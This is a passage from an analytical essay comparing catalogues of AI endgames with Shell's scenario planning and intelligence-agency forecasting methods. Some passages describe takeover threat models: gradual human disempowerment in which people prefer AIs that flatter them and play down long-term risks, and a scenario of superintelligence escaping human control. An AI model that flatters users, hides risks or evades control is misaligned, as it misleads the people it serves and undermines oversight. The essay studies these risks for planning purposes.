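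A different objection, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that even if AI does all the work, some people will own the companies and machines and receive the income. Most people might lose their influence, but it is hard to see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose theirs, since loyal AI advisers would warn them of the danger. On this view, gradual disempowerment either relies on misaligned AI or ends with a few people in charge. The essay's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

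The key question is whether loyal and truthful advisers would enable rivals to cooperate. Small states in an arms race might use them to negotiate a settlement or to race more cleverly. The same essay sketches a version of the danger that its writer found more convincing than expected. In it, some 20 leading AI companies compete, and people come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. They see nothing wrong with letting AIs spend a growing share of the world's resources on worthless projects. The few who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks.

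Not every catalogue needs a separate category for gradual disempowerment. Herrington's definition of AI takeover applies however the AI gained control, so it already covers a gradual loss of human control once that loss is complete. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify, because people may still own property and hold elections that matter less each year. To include it, an author has to treat control as a matter of degree.

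The catalogues need another axis for how an outcome comes about, since measures that stop a rogue AI would do little against competition between companies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers one, classifying gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and the work of many agents. But it marks several other dimensions as "variable", and these don't help to identify this risk.

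Researchers can already study small losses of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use AI in real conversations and finds that relying on it is harmful when it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not really their own, but not harmful in itself. The study links these distortions to the larger danger through competition, arguing that if teams of people and AIs express distorted values but work more efficiently than people alone, those values will spread through the economy.

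Writers also disagree about whether losing control would be bad. Kulveit and colleagues regard even a comfortable form of it as an enormous loss of human potential. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Whichever side is right, a catalogue should record who makes decisions separately from how well people live.

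### Merging with machines

When Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs fit in the Five Worlds, Aaronson named it "Cyborgia" and divided it among three of them. Tegmark's earlier list also spreads the merger of humans with machines across several scenarios. In Conn's summary, cyborgs appear in the Libertarian utopia, the Egalitarian utopia and Gatekeeper, and uploaded minds appear in the first two. Because merger can occur under so many political arrangements, a catalogue needs an axis for it, such as how far people have changed, rather than a single category.

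Adding merger as an axis would make some of the others harder to use. Sandberg describes a future in which most people turn themselves into software. A minority who stay behind to look after the biosphere believe that the others have in some sense committed suicide, so the two groups would disagree about whether most of humanity had survived. Likewise, if a person's mind is partly an AI, there may be no answer to whether humans or AIs are in control. An author who adds this axis must therefore also say who counts as human.

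### Different outcomes in different places

Most catalogues give the whole world one outcome. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and along different paths, because institutions differ. The European Union's social protections may help it absorb job losses, the Chinese Communist Party can control the technology and the public discussion of it, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. These differences count against Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be global, though competition between the blocs could still push them in the same direction.

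Outcomes may also differ between people in the same city. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe possibility in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. A few owners might then live in something like Futurama while their neighbours lived in AI-Dystopia.

An author could describe such a future by giving the share of people living under each outcome, for example 30% in one and 70% in another. These shares would tell apart a world where a small minority suffers and one where a small minority prospers, whereas a "mixed world" cell or another yes-or-no axis would show little. The author would still have to describe how the groups affect each other, since a prosperous region may not stay prosperous if its neighbour builds a hostile superintelligence.

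### Recovery after disaster

Herrington describes his Major Catastrophe as a disaster that puts humanity back in the Middle Ages. People could recover from that, as they moved beyond the Middle Ages before, and face the choice about superintelligence again. One commenter asked what could move humanity from one of Herrington's outcomes to another, which a list of end states doesn't show.

The catalogue needs links between its cells, each with a probability. Adding a cell called "recovery" would not be enough, because recovery leads on to other outcomes. Suppose that in any century an advanced civilisation has a 10% chance of collapse, and a collapsed one has a 50% chance of recovery. In the long run, the world spends 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one sixth, of its centuries in collapse, and neither condition is permanent. If each collapse also carries a fixed chance of extinction, however small, humanity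 will eventually die out, and extinction is the only permanent outcome.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a small change in the links can matter more than which cell the world is in today. Sandberg suggests that spreading into space could bring about such a change. If humanity founded several independent civilisations there, the survivors could resettle the territory of any that collapsed, making a collapse less likely to lead to extinction.

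### Values nobody has conceived

Sandberg also argues that what matters in the universe may have grown in stages. At first there was only plasma, then living things, then animals that could feel pleasure and pain, and eventually people with ideas about justice. He sees no reason for this to stop with us. We may be like primordial slime that takes photosynthesis to be the greatest good, and beings with different minds might discover something more important than everything we now value.

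If he is right, no author can add the missing future as a cell, since nobody can describe it. A residual class could include it, but nobody could rank that class. The argument is speculative, and it gives no reason to expect that people today would welcome the new values. More ordinary changes in values cause a similar problem. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues that almost nobody has set out a positive vision of life after superintelligence, but warns against choosing an ideal society now, because past utopias often look dystopian to later generations.

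An author can still add an axis for whether a future leaves people free to discover new values and act on them. A future's permanence, which qualifies it as an endgame, can count against it on this axis. Sandberg prefers open-ended futures because they leave people this freedom, and he distrusts any perfect society that requires everybody to do the same thing. He accepts that a single world authority might be worth having if it prevented extinction, but if its values were even subtly wrong, most of the future's potential would be lost.

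## Shell's scenario planning, which does not aim at a complete list

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell has written scenarios since 1971, but its planners soon stopped trying to cover every future they could not rule out. Pierre Wack, the best known of them, at first encouraged his team to consider any scenario they could not logically show to be implausible. He later decided that this rule produced too many scenarios to be effective, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013). The team's early sets had six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers tended to treat the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the team usually wrote two.

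### From nuclear war to oil

Shell's planners took the idea of scenarios from Herman Kahn, who had studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, and was notorious for arguing that people could survive one. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. Shell was an early client, as Turnbull (2022) recounts in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*. Wack, who then made oil forecasts for Shell's French subsidiary, met Kahn in California in 1965.

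Companies were receptive to Kahn's ideas. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) reports that by the end of the 1960s many corporate planners believed their forecasts had led companies to invest millions in futures that would never come. Shell's own forecasting system, the Unified Planning Machinery, covered the next six years and was based on the assumption that existing trends would continue.

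Wack and his colleague Ted Newland adapted Kahn's approach, asking above all that a scenario be plausible. They did not attach probabilities to their scenarios, as American planners came to do, or concentrate on what ought to happen, as a French school of the same period did.

### Separating what is certain from what is not

Wack's first experiment, in France, produced four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether the government would open up the oil market or keep its restrictions. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* that the scenarios led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies.

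Shell's top managers saw another set of four scenarios in 1971, and it was no more useful to them. In the first, existing trends continued; in the second, oil-producing governments tripled the taxes they took; in the third, economic growth halved; and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power grew at the expense of oil. The managers were used to risk, since they often had to decide whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on exploration. But they had geological theory to help them reason about exploration, and the scenarios gave them nothing comparable.

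Wack concluded that planners must first separate what is predetermined from what is uncertain. Predetermined elements are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can be sure that floods will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

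His team looked for the same kind of certainty in oil. Demand forecasts assumed that the exporting countries would keep raising production, so the team asked whether each country had a reason to. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, and it would then gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would earn more than it could usefully spend. When the team sorted the exporters by their reserves and their ability to spend the income, it found no country with plenty of both. The countries that had the oil would therefore not want to pump as much as importers expected to buy. Wack came to see a disruption as predetermined, though its date, the size of the price rise and governments' reactions remained uncertain.

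In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the three A scenarios, a supply crisis came in 1975, when the exporters' price agreement was due for renegotiation. Private companies solved the crisis in one scenario, governments solved it in another, and nobody solved it in the third. The three B scenarios, in which there was somehow enough oil, were meant to show managers what they had to believe if they expected business as usual.

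The B3 scenario, for example, needed three miracles. First, every producing region had to find enough new oil at the same time, and Shell's exploration staff saw a 30% chance of that in any one region. With five independent regions, the chance would be 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2%. Second, exporters had to be happy to sell oil they would have done better to keep. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to make up the loss. B3 was useful because managers could see that it was impossible, whereas a future is normally included in an endgame catalogue because the writer thinks it possible.

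Even so, at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. This shocked Wack into changing his goal. He argued that every manager acts within a mental model of the world, which he called a "microcosm", and that planners achieve nothing unless they change it, however good their document is. The 1973 scenarios therefore treated the crisis as the expected outcome. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed it by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a crisis that came late. The team also told exploration managers that the crisis would soon take most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that they would soon be in a low-growth industry.

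Having many scenarios makes this aim harder to achieve. Wack's second 1985 article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, opens with a futurist who had shown him six scenarios. Wack found them beautifully written but "impenetrable", and he thought his own six from 1972 had also been far too many.

### How much Shell foresaw of the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Oil exporters imposed an embargo and cut production, and the price of oil quadrupled. Shell's reputation for foresight dates from this crisis, although Wack wrote that his team had not known how soon the disruption would come or how high prices would go.

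Figures in Jefferson's (2022) *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* make the achievement look smaller. Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked in the scenario team. A Shell report of January 1971 included no price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15, in one called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, which turned out to be about right. In May 1973 the planners issued a report about a single crisis scenario, but they called it "an extreme assumption".

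Jefferson also disputes Wack's date for the image of Shell as a canoeist approaching "the rapids". Wack describes it as part of the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson says the term first appeared in a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Turnbull reproduces a river diagram from that report, which supports Jefferson, at least about the image.

Fosbrook calls it an "urban legend" that scenarios enabled Shell to anticipate the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and cites a 2012 article by Jefferson and a book by Kupers and Wilkinson in support. He traces the legend largely to business journalists and publishers from the late 1980s onwards, who had books and magazines to sell and presented Wack as a visionary. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, sees the scenarios as tools of influence that Shell used to project a future without resource limits, in which multinational oil companies still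 had an important place.

Turnbull accepts that much of Wack's reputation was created later, but disagrees that the scenarios had little effect. He finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios influenced Shell, and in British government archives that they affected how ministers responded to the crisis. He also notes that the crisis began roughly two years earlier than Wack expected.

The scenarios' influence did not always benefit Shell. The 1971 scenario in which coal and nuclear power grew reflected thinking that led Shell to buy half of a nuclear company, Gulf General Atomics, in 1973. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the company's reactor profitably, and its partner bought out Shell's share in 1981.

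Shell's planners were right about the direction of the change and its political cause, but their date was off by two years and their highest price was only about half the actual price. That was still much better than expecting existing trends to continue. It is harder to say whether this foresight helped Shell, because it was of little use unless managers acted on it. Even the journalist Art Kleiner, who did much to spread Wack's fame, wrote in strategy+business that most companies struggle to base decisions on the scenarios they imagine.

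### Two axes and four stories

Wilkinson and Kupers say that the two-axis grids many people now associate with scenario planning were never central to Shell's practice. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted the grids at a consultancy, Global Business Network.

Suppose that a health service uses the method to plan how many radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, it should train.

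1. The planners name the focal decision, which is how many training places to fund this year. It takes more than a decade to train a radiologist, so they need to look at least that far ahead.
2. They list the driving forces that will affect the result, such as the ageing of the population, the accuracy of AI at reading scans, the law on who may sign a diagnosis and the price of scanners.
3. They set aside whatever is predetermined and choose the two remaining forces that are most important and most uncertain. Ageing is largely predetermined, since everyone who will be over 70 in ten years' time is already alive. They choose the accuracy of AI and the law.
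4. They cross the two axes and write a story about how each of the four combinations could come about.
5. They test the decision against all four stories and agree on indicators, observable events that would suggest which story is coming true.

| | A doctor must sign every diagnosis | AI may sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads scans better than doctors do | Finished reports pile up, waiting for signatures | Hospitals need few radiologists |
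| AI makes too many mistakes | Radiologists stay as scarce as they are today | Some hospitals cut staff too early and have to rehire them after a scandal |

Funding many more training places would waste money in the top right scenario but help in the bottom left one. Giving all trainees a broad medical education and letting them specialise late would work acceptably in all four scenarios. One good indicator of which scenario is emerging would be the first decision by a country to let AI sign a diagnosis alone.

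Each story describes only one of the many futures in its corner, so the four stories are not a complete list, even though every future lies somewhere on the grid's two axes. None of them includes a cheap blood test that makes most scans unnecessary, although such a test would matter more to the decision than either axis. Planners can draw an axis only for an uncertainty they have already thought of, and Theo Postma and Franz Liebl have criticised the method for screening out surprises.

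The people in a project may also disagree about what the axes are for. Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt found three contradictory readings of the axes in a Dutch planning project. Similar disagreement could arise in the radiology exercise. One planner might treat the axes as causes from which each story must follow, another as a temporary aid for writing the stories, and a third as labels for presenting them to a minister. If a story no longer fits its corner, the first planner will want to rewrite it and the second won't mind.

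### What makes a good set

Planners judge scenarios by five criteria, which Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) bring together in *Polyscene*. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. Shell says that some events in its own scenarios may be only remote possibilities. A scenario is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another, relevant if it bears on the client's decision, and challenging if it conflicts with what the client expects. The fifth criterion, differentiation, requires the scenarios in a set to differ in structure. Two scenarios that differ only in whether oil costs $20 or $40 a barrel would not meet it, because they are variations on one base case.

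Scenarios are hard to make both relevant and challenging, because managers ignore those too far from their own concerns. Wack compared the task to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to be in front of the fish but close enough to reach.

Completeness is not one of the five criteria, and it would often conflict with them, because a complete list must include futures that the client already expects and futures that make no difference to the decision.

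| | Scenario planning at Shell | Catalogues of AI endgames |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Managers with decisions to make | Usually researchers or the general public |
| Time horizon | Mostly up to about 30 years | Often centuries, and 10,000 years for Tegmark |
| Number of futures | Two to seven | From two to 73 |
| Attention to paths | The story of how events unfold is the main product | Most describe end states and say little about how the world reached them |
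| Completeness | Not sought | Sought by Herrington, disclaimed by Tegmark and by Aaronson and Barak |

Shell has also generally avoided pairing a good future with a bad one. Wilkinson and Kupers explain that people have nothing to learn in heaven and do not want to visit hell. Aaronson and Barak's five worlds contain two such pairs. These pairs suit a debate about what to hope for, but a manager learns nothing new from reading that Futurama is preferable to AI-Dystopia.

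The strongest reason to seek completeness anyway is that some endgames are permanent. In the E&E News article *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus*, critics said that Shell's planners seemed to have missed the fall in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic hurt Shell, but its planners could write new scenarios afterwards. Nobody could do so after human extinction, so people who compile endgame catalogues have more reason than Shell to search for missing futures.

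Another critic in the same article pointed out that Shell's scenarios do not consider public ownership of the oil industry. This kind of gap is harder for a company's planners to correct than for someone writing a public catalogue, because the planners write for managers who have little interest in a world without their company.

### Five AI futures for policymakers

Some recent AI scenarios follow Shell in aiming to inform decisions and leaving out probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, says it modelled them partly on Shell's 2025 Energy Security Scenarios, which it valued for showing how geopolitics and scarce resources can speed up or hold back a technology. But it thought two axes were too few for AI, so it used a form of general morphological analysis instead.

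The team began with 25 parameters and dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others, which left nine. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The nine include whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, whether anyone knows how to align very capable systems, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed on binding limits. Each has a yes-or-no answer, so there are 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations.

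The team then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and gives four of its rules as examples. One excludes an escalating AI race between the United States and China in a world where AI has not sped up AI research. Another excludes powerful, freely downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale. The team excluded this combination because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers, although it did not consider the combination unlikely. Taken literally, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced the remaining combinations to about ten storylines by discussing which differences would matter to a decision, so the selection depended more on its judgment than on arithmetic.

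One of the rules removes more than the team seems to have intended. Under this rule, without an international agreement, one developer cannot be at least a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. This is right if the front-runner is American. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the leading American developer is behind, and so less than a year ahead, which means the rule also removes the case where a Chinese developer has a long lead.

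This would be a serious error in a list that claimed to be complete, but the Centre for Future Generations made no such claim and asked 20 outside experts to look for gaps. The team's first arms-race scenario led to open conflict, but some reviewers thought the two powers might settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. Each story is told year by year, and several share an opening and separate only at a critical event, so a policymaker can see which event would rule out which ending.

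### Every outcome that a model allows

Abdelwahed and colleagues think that small workshops explore too few futures and favour familiar ones. Their program, Polyscene, generates every outcome a model can reach within a fixed number of events. The analyst describes the starting situation, the possible events, with their conditions and effects, and what the actors want. The analyst also chooses the drivers, the features on which two outcomes must differ to count as separate scenarios. The program encodes the criteria for a good scenario as rules. It does not rank its results by likelihood.

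They illustrate this with a simplified version of the 1973 crisis. The drivers are whether the oil exporters act together and whether the Middle East is at war. In one sequence, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the exporters impose an embargo. In another, the exporters split and the importing country's economy grows. A rule excludes any story in which the exporters split and the embargo continues, because an embargo can last only while they are united.

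In the first real test, the program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible combinations of war and peace. The program reached eight of these combinations, and five of the pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three wars broke out among the six countries in the following five years, and the program had found all three.

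If each war involved one pair, someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But random choice is an easy standard to beat, because anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have named several pairs of hostile countries. The starting data were also from 2021, but the researchers built the model later, when they knew which wars had broken out.

The second test covered how trouble on four shipping routes could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. For the Suez Canal, the program's results included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea from December 2023. This success is limited because the program gave only three outcomes for each route, such as closure, diversion or both, and almost any serious trouble would have matched one of them.

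It missed the production stops of January 2024, the kind of consequence a manufacturer would most want to know about in advance. Completing the search could not have exposed this gap, because the program returns everything the model allows within the budget, whether or not that includes what actually happens.

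## Alternative futures in intelligence analysis

The war of October 1973, which set off the oil crisis that Shell's planners had partly foreseen, took Israeli and American intelligence by surprise. Analysts knew that Egyptian and Syrian troops were gathering, but believed that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. The CIA's guide to analytical methods, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), lists this belief among assumptions that nobody challenged in time. It also lists the assumption that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors because he was still developing weapons of mass destruction.

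Such mistakes have psychological and social causes. People adjust their early judgments too little when new evidence arrives, and they look harder for facts that support what they already think. A team that must give its minister a clear answer also tends to settle on one story too soon. To hedge against these tendencies, the CIA's Sherman Kent Center recommends "alternative analysis", which challenges assumptions and widens the range of outcomes considered. RAND quotes the official commission on the Iraq failure, which found that analysts had been too wedded to their assumptions.

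A 2004 law requires American intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", which break an analyst's reasoning into explicit steps that colleagues can check. But at one agency, about a third of the 80 analysts who answered a survey said they never used the techniques.

### The key assumptions check

The *Primer* describes twelve techniques. One of the simplest is the key assumptions check, which works best at the start of a project and has four steps:

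1. The analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. They list all the premises, stated and unstated, that the conclusion needs.
3. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. They keep only the premises that the conclusion cannot do without, and note what events or information would undermine each one.

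The *Primer* applies the check to the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. Investigators first assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. Using the check, they would have seen that they risked little by assuming the sniper was male, but more by ruling out suspects who were not white or dismissing other vehicles. The snipers were a man and a teenage boy, both black, in a blue car.

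Herrington does much of this when he admits that he assumes the world will settle down and explains why. To complete the fourth step, he would have to name something that would change his mind, such as a superintelligence whose goals shift noticeably as it learns.

### Alternative futures and indicators

When a situation is too complex or uncertain for a single forecast, the *Primer* recommends alternative futures analysis, which is essentially the two-axis method that Schwartz promoted after leaving Shell. The main difference is who takes part. Analysts first interview experts and officials to choose the central issue, and then experts from inside and outside the government brainstorm the forces that could affect it. After the group chooses two axes and writes four stories, the analysts draw up indicators for each story, and policymakers consider how their present policies would fare in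 all four. Involving officials from the start may help with Wack's problem of managers ignoring his scenarios.

The *Primer* also describes indicators as a separate technique. Analysts start with competing scenarios and list the events, statements or activities they would expect to see under each. They then review the lists regularly and judge which scenario is emerging by how many of its indicators have changed. Agreeing on the lists in advance makes it harder for analysts to reinterpret every new event as support for what they already believed.

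Counting indicators can mislead, because some are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the world is heading for Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and sees drug discovery speed up, legal advice become cheap and wages rise. If each of these had a 60% chance in Futurama and a 50% chance in AI-Dystopia, and they are independent, together they multiply the odds in favour of Futurama by 1.2<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.7. Then a large democracy uses AI surveillance to cancel its elections, which had a 50% chance in AI-Dystopia but only a 5% chance in Futurama. That multiplies the odds in favour of AI-Dystopia by ten. Three of the four indicators favour Futurama, but taken together they favour AI-Dystopia by nearly six to one.

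### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses deals with this problem by focusing on evidence that distinguishes between the possibilities. Heuer (1999), a CIA veteran, described the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses and the relevant evidence, marks in a table whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and discards items that fit every hypothesis equally well. The analyst then tries to disprove the hypotheses rather than confirm them, so the leading hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and says what future events would change the assessment.

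Heuer's example is from 1993, when American missiles had hit the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence and analysts wondered whether Iraq would retaliate. The table shows four of the items he considered.

| Evidence | Iraq will not retaliate | Iraq will sponsor minor terrorist acts | Iraq is planning a major terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein says he will not retaliate | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
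| Iraq launched no terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Iraq's radio broadcasts to its agents increase | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq tells its embassies to take more security precautions | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

Saddam's statement is useless as evidence because he would have said the same thing whatever he intended. Heuer compares such items to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. On the other three items, minor terrorism is the only hypothesis with nothing against it. Heuer warns, however, that the table should reflect the analyst's judgment, not determine it.

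The three hypotheses do not cover everything Iraq could have done. For example, it could have fired on the American aircraft that patrolled its skies, which would have been retaliation but not terrorism. An analyst who eliminates two of the hypotheses has therefore not proved the third, and the same is true of a reader who rules out every listed AI endgame but one. Heuer knew that people overlook what a list omits, and his book describes the car-fault experiment with mechanics.

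The usual remedy, adding a residual class, works badly here. "Iraq will do something else" makes no specific prediction, so no evidence is inconsistent with it, and it would always rank first or tie for first. Vague hypotheses have a smaller version of this advantage, which may partly explain the success of "minor terrorist acts". If the method were applied to AI endgames, it would be hard to accumulate evidence against a cell as broad as Herrington's No ASI, while a detailed story such as *AI 2027* could fail because of a single wrong date.

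### How well the techniques work

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested whether the method improves judgments when the list of hypotheses is complete. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use it or to work without any prescribed method. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. From these figures, the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and compare the analysts' answers with them.

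The analysts who had learned the method did not follow all of its steps. Dhami and colleagues found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also found signs that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Analysts who used it were less likely to take account of the size of each tribe.

This last result arises because the table leaves out how likely each hypothesis was at the start. A piece of evidence might be twice as common in the tribe that makes up 5% of the population as in the one that makes up 45%. It would then point to the smaller tribe, but the person would still be 0.45/(2 × 0.05) = 4.5 times as likely to belong to the larger one.

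The method was bound to do poorly in this experiment because the starting probabilities were so unequal, and in real intelligence problems analysts often don't know such probabilities. The experiment also gave participants the four hypotheses, so it didn't test whether the method helps people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss, which is what matters most for endgames.

Simple arithmetic helped much more than the method did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%, and then combined several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. This also requires a complete list of possible answers. If the right answer is missing, making the probabilities add up to 100% divides its share among the wrong ones.

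Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, make two broader criticisms. First, the techniques treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. A technique that cures overconfidence may leave analysts underconfident, and agencies don't measure whether this has happened. Second, breaking a problem into parts may add random error. Even Heuer's small table requires twelve judgments, and an analyst who repeated the exercise a month later might make several of them differently. These criticisms don't prove that the techniques fail, but they are reasons to test them.

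Some evidence suggests that structured analytic techniques widen the range of possibilities analysts consider. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND pilot study, compared a sample of intelligence publications. Those that used the techniques generally covered more potential outcomes and implications than the others, although some did not make their key assumptions or logic clear. The study was not an experiment, so part of the difference may come from which analysts use the techniques or which topics seem to need them. Covering more outcomes also does not necessarily make an assessment more accurate.

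Analysts can pursue both aims together. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that aligning the techniques more closely with forecasting methods would improve analysts' judgments about the future. Analysts can score an indicator that has a date and a probability like any other forecast, so they could find out whether their lists of indicators work.

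### Global Trends

The best-known public use of alternative futures by an intelligence body was *Global Trends*. The US National Intelligence Council published this report every four years from 1997 to give each new administration a view of the next two decades. The seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040*, appeared in March 2021. It begins with demographics, the environment, economics and technology, which the council could project with reasonable confidence, much as Wack began with what was predetermined. It then covers how people and governments might respond.

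The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* derives five scenarios from its answers to three questions: how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritise.

| Scenario | What happens | Global challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States leads a resurgence of democracies | Gradually worsen |
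| A World Adrift | China is the leading state but does not dominate the world | Gradually worsen |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China both prosper and compete for leadership of a divided world | Gradually worsen |
| Separate Silos | Globalisation breaks down, and countries form economic and security blocs to protect themselves | Especially severe |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Environmental disasters lead to revolutionary change from below | Especially severe |

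Even if each of the three questions had only two answers, there would be eight combinations, so five scenarios could not represent them all. The National Intelligence Council called the scenarios plausible, distinctive and illustrative, and did not claim that they covered every combination. It said they were not predictions and expected the future to unfold in ways it had not foreseen.

Covering a possibility did not always help much. The 2017 edition of *Global Trends* described an imaginary pandemic in 2023 that cut global travel and slowed trade. After Covid-19, the National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* acknowledged that earlier editions had imagined pandemics but lacked "a full picture" of how disruptive one could be. The council was roughly right about the date but had not worked out the consequences in enough detail. An endgame catalogue with an entry for "AI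 takeover" may give readers a similar false sense that they have dealt with the subject.

Scenario writers also struggle to imagine futures unlike the present. The Hart-Rudman Commission, which the US government set up in the late 1990s to rethink national security, reviewed 20 national security scenario studies and found that most extrapolated current worries. Extrapolation can still produce a correct warning. In 1999, two years before the attacks of September 11, the commission itself warned that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". It was partly extrapolating, since terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. But studies that extend the same worries offer much less variety than one would expect from their number, and the same is true of AI catalogues that borrow from Tegmark.

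The series ended before its eighth edition. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote the series. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the cut was part of a reorganisation that would reduce the staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) from nearly 2,000 that February to about 1,300.

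ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the changes accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda. It says that Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and found that it violated professional standards and promoted an agenda "counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The fact sheet does not quote the draft or name a standard it broke, so readers cannot check the claim about standards. Running counter to the President's priorities would not necessarily be a fault in a set of scenarios, because planners at Shell and elsewhere want scenarios to challenge what the client expects.

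Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever had a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told *The New York Times* that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. The outlet notes that a later administration would struggle to revive the series because a new team would first have to gather a great deal of data.

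American intelligence still publishes a yearly review of threats, but its horizon is much shorter than that of *Global Trends*, for which it was never a substitute. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers AI and quantum computing and concentrates on threats during the next year, which leaves little room to consider where AI might eventually lead.

### AI scenarios for national security

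Think tanks have applied the approach to advanced AI. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND describe eight possible futures with AGI, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and what happens to the balance of power. The futures range from a stronger United States to stronger adversaries, and include one in which development stops.

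The *Primer* calls for two uncertain forces as axes, but one of RAND's axes is an outcome. This makes RAND's grid less useful for working out what a given cause would lead to. The advantage is that RAND has to include outcomes its American readers would dislike and explain how each could happen.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, describes futures that differ mainly in how capable AI becomes and who, if anyone, controls it. They include a stall in AI progress, intense competition, dominance by a single power and a superintelligence that escapes human control. Aaronson and Barak use similar axes, but these scenarios are for governments that have to protect a particular country.

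Having such a client avoids a weakness of the endgame catalogues, which often treat humanity as a single actor. If the United States gains power and China loses it, a national-security analyst has to record a different outcome for each country. But this approach also takes a narrower view of what matters, because an assessment of national power has no obvious place for questions such as whether AIs can suffer or whether people still find life worth living in 300 years.

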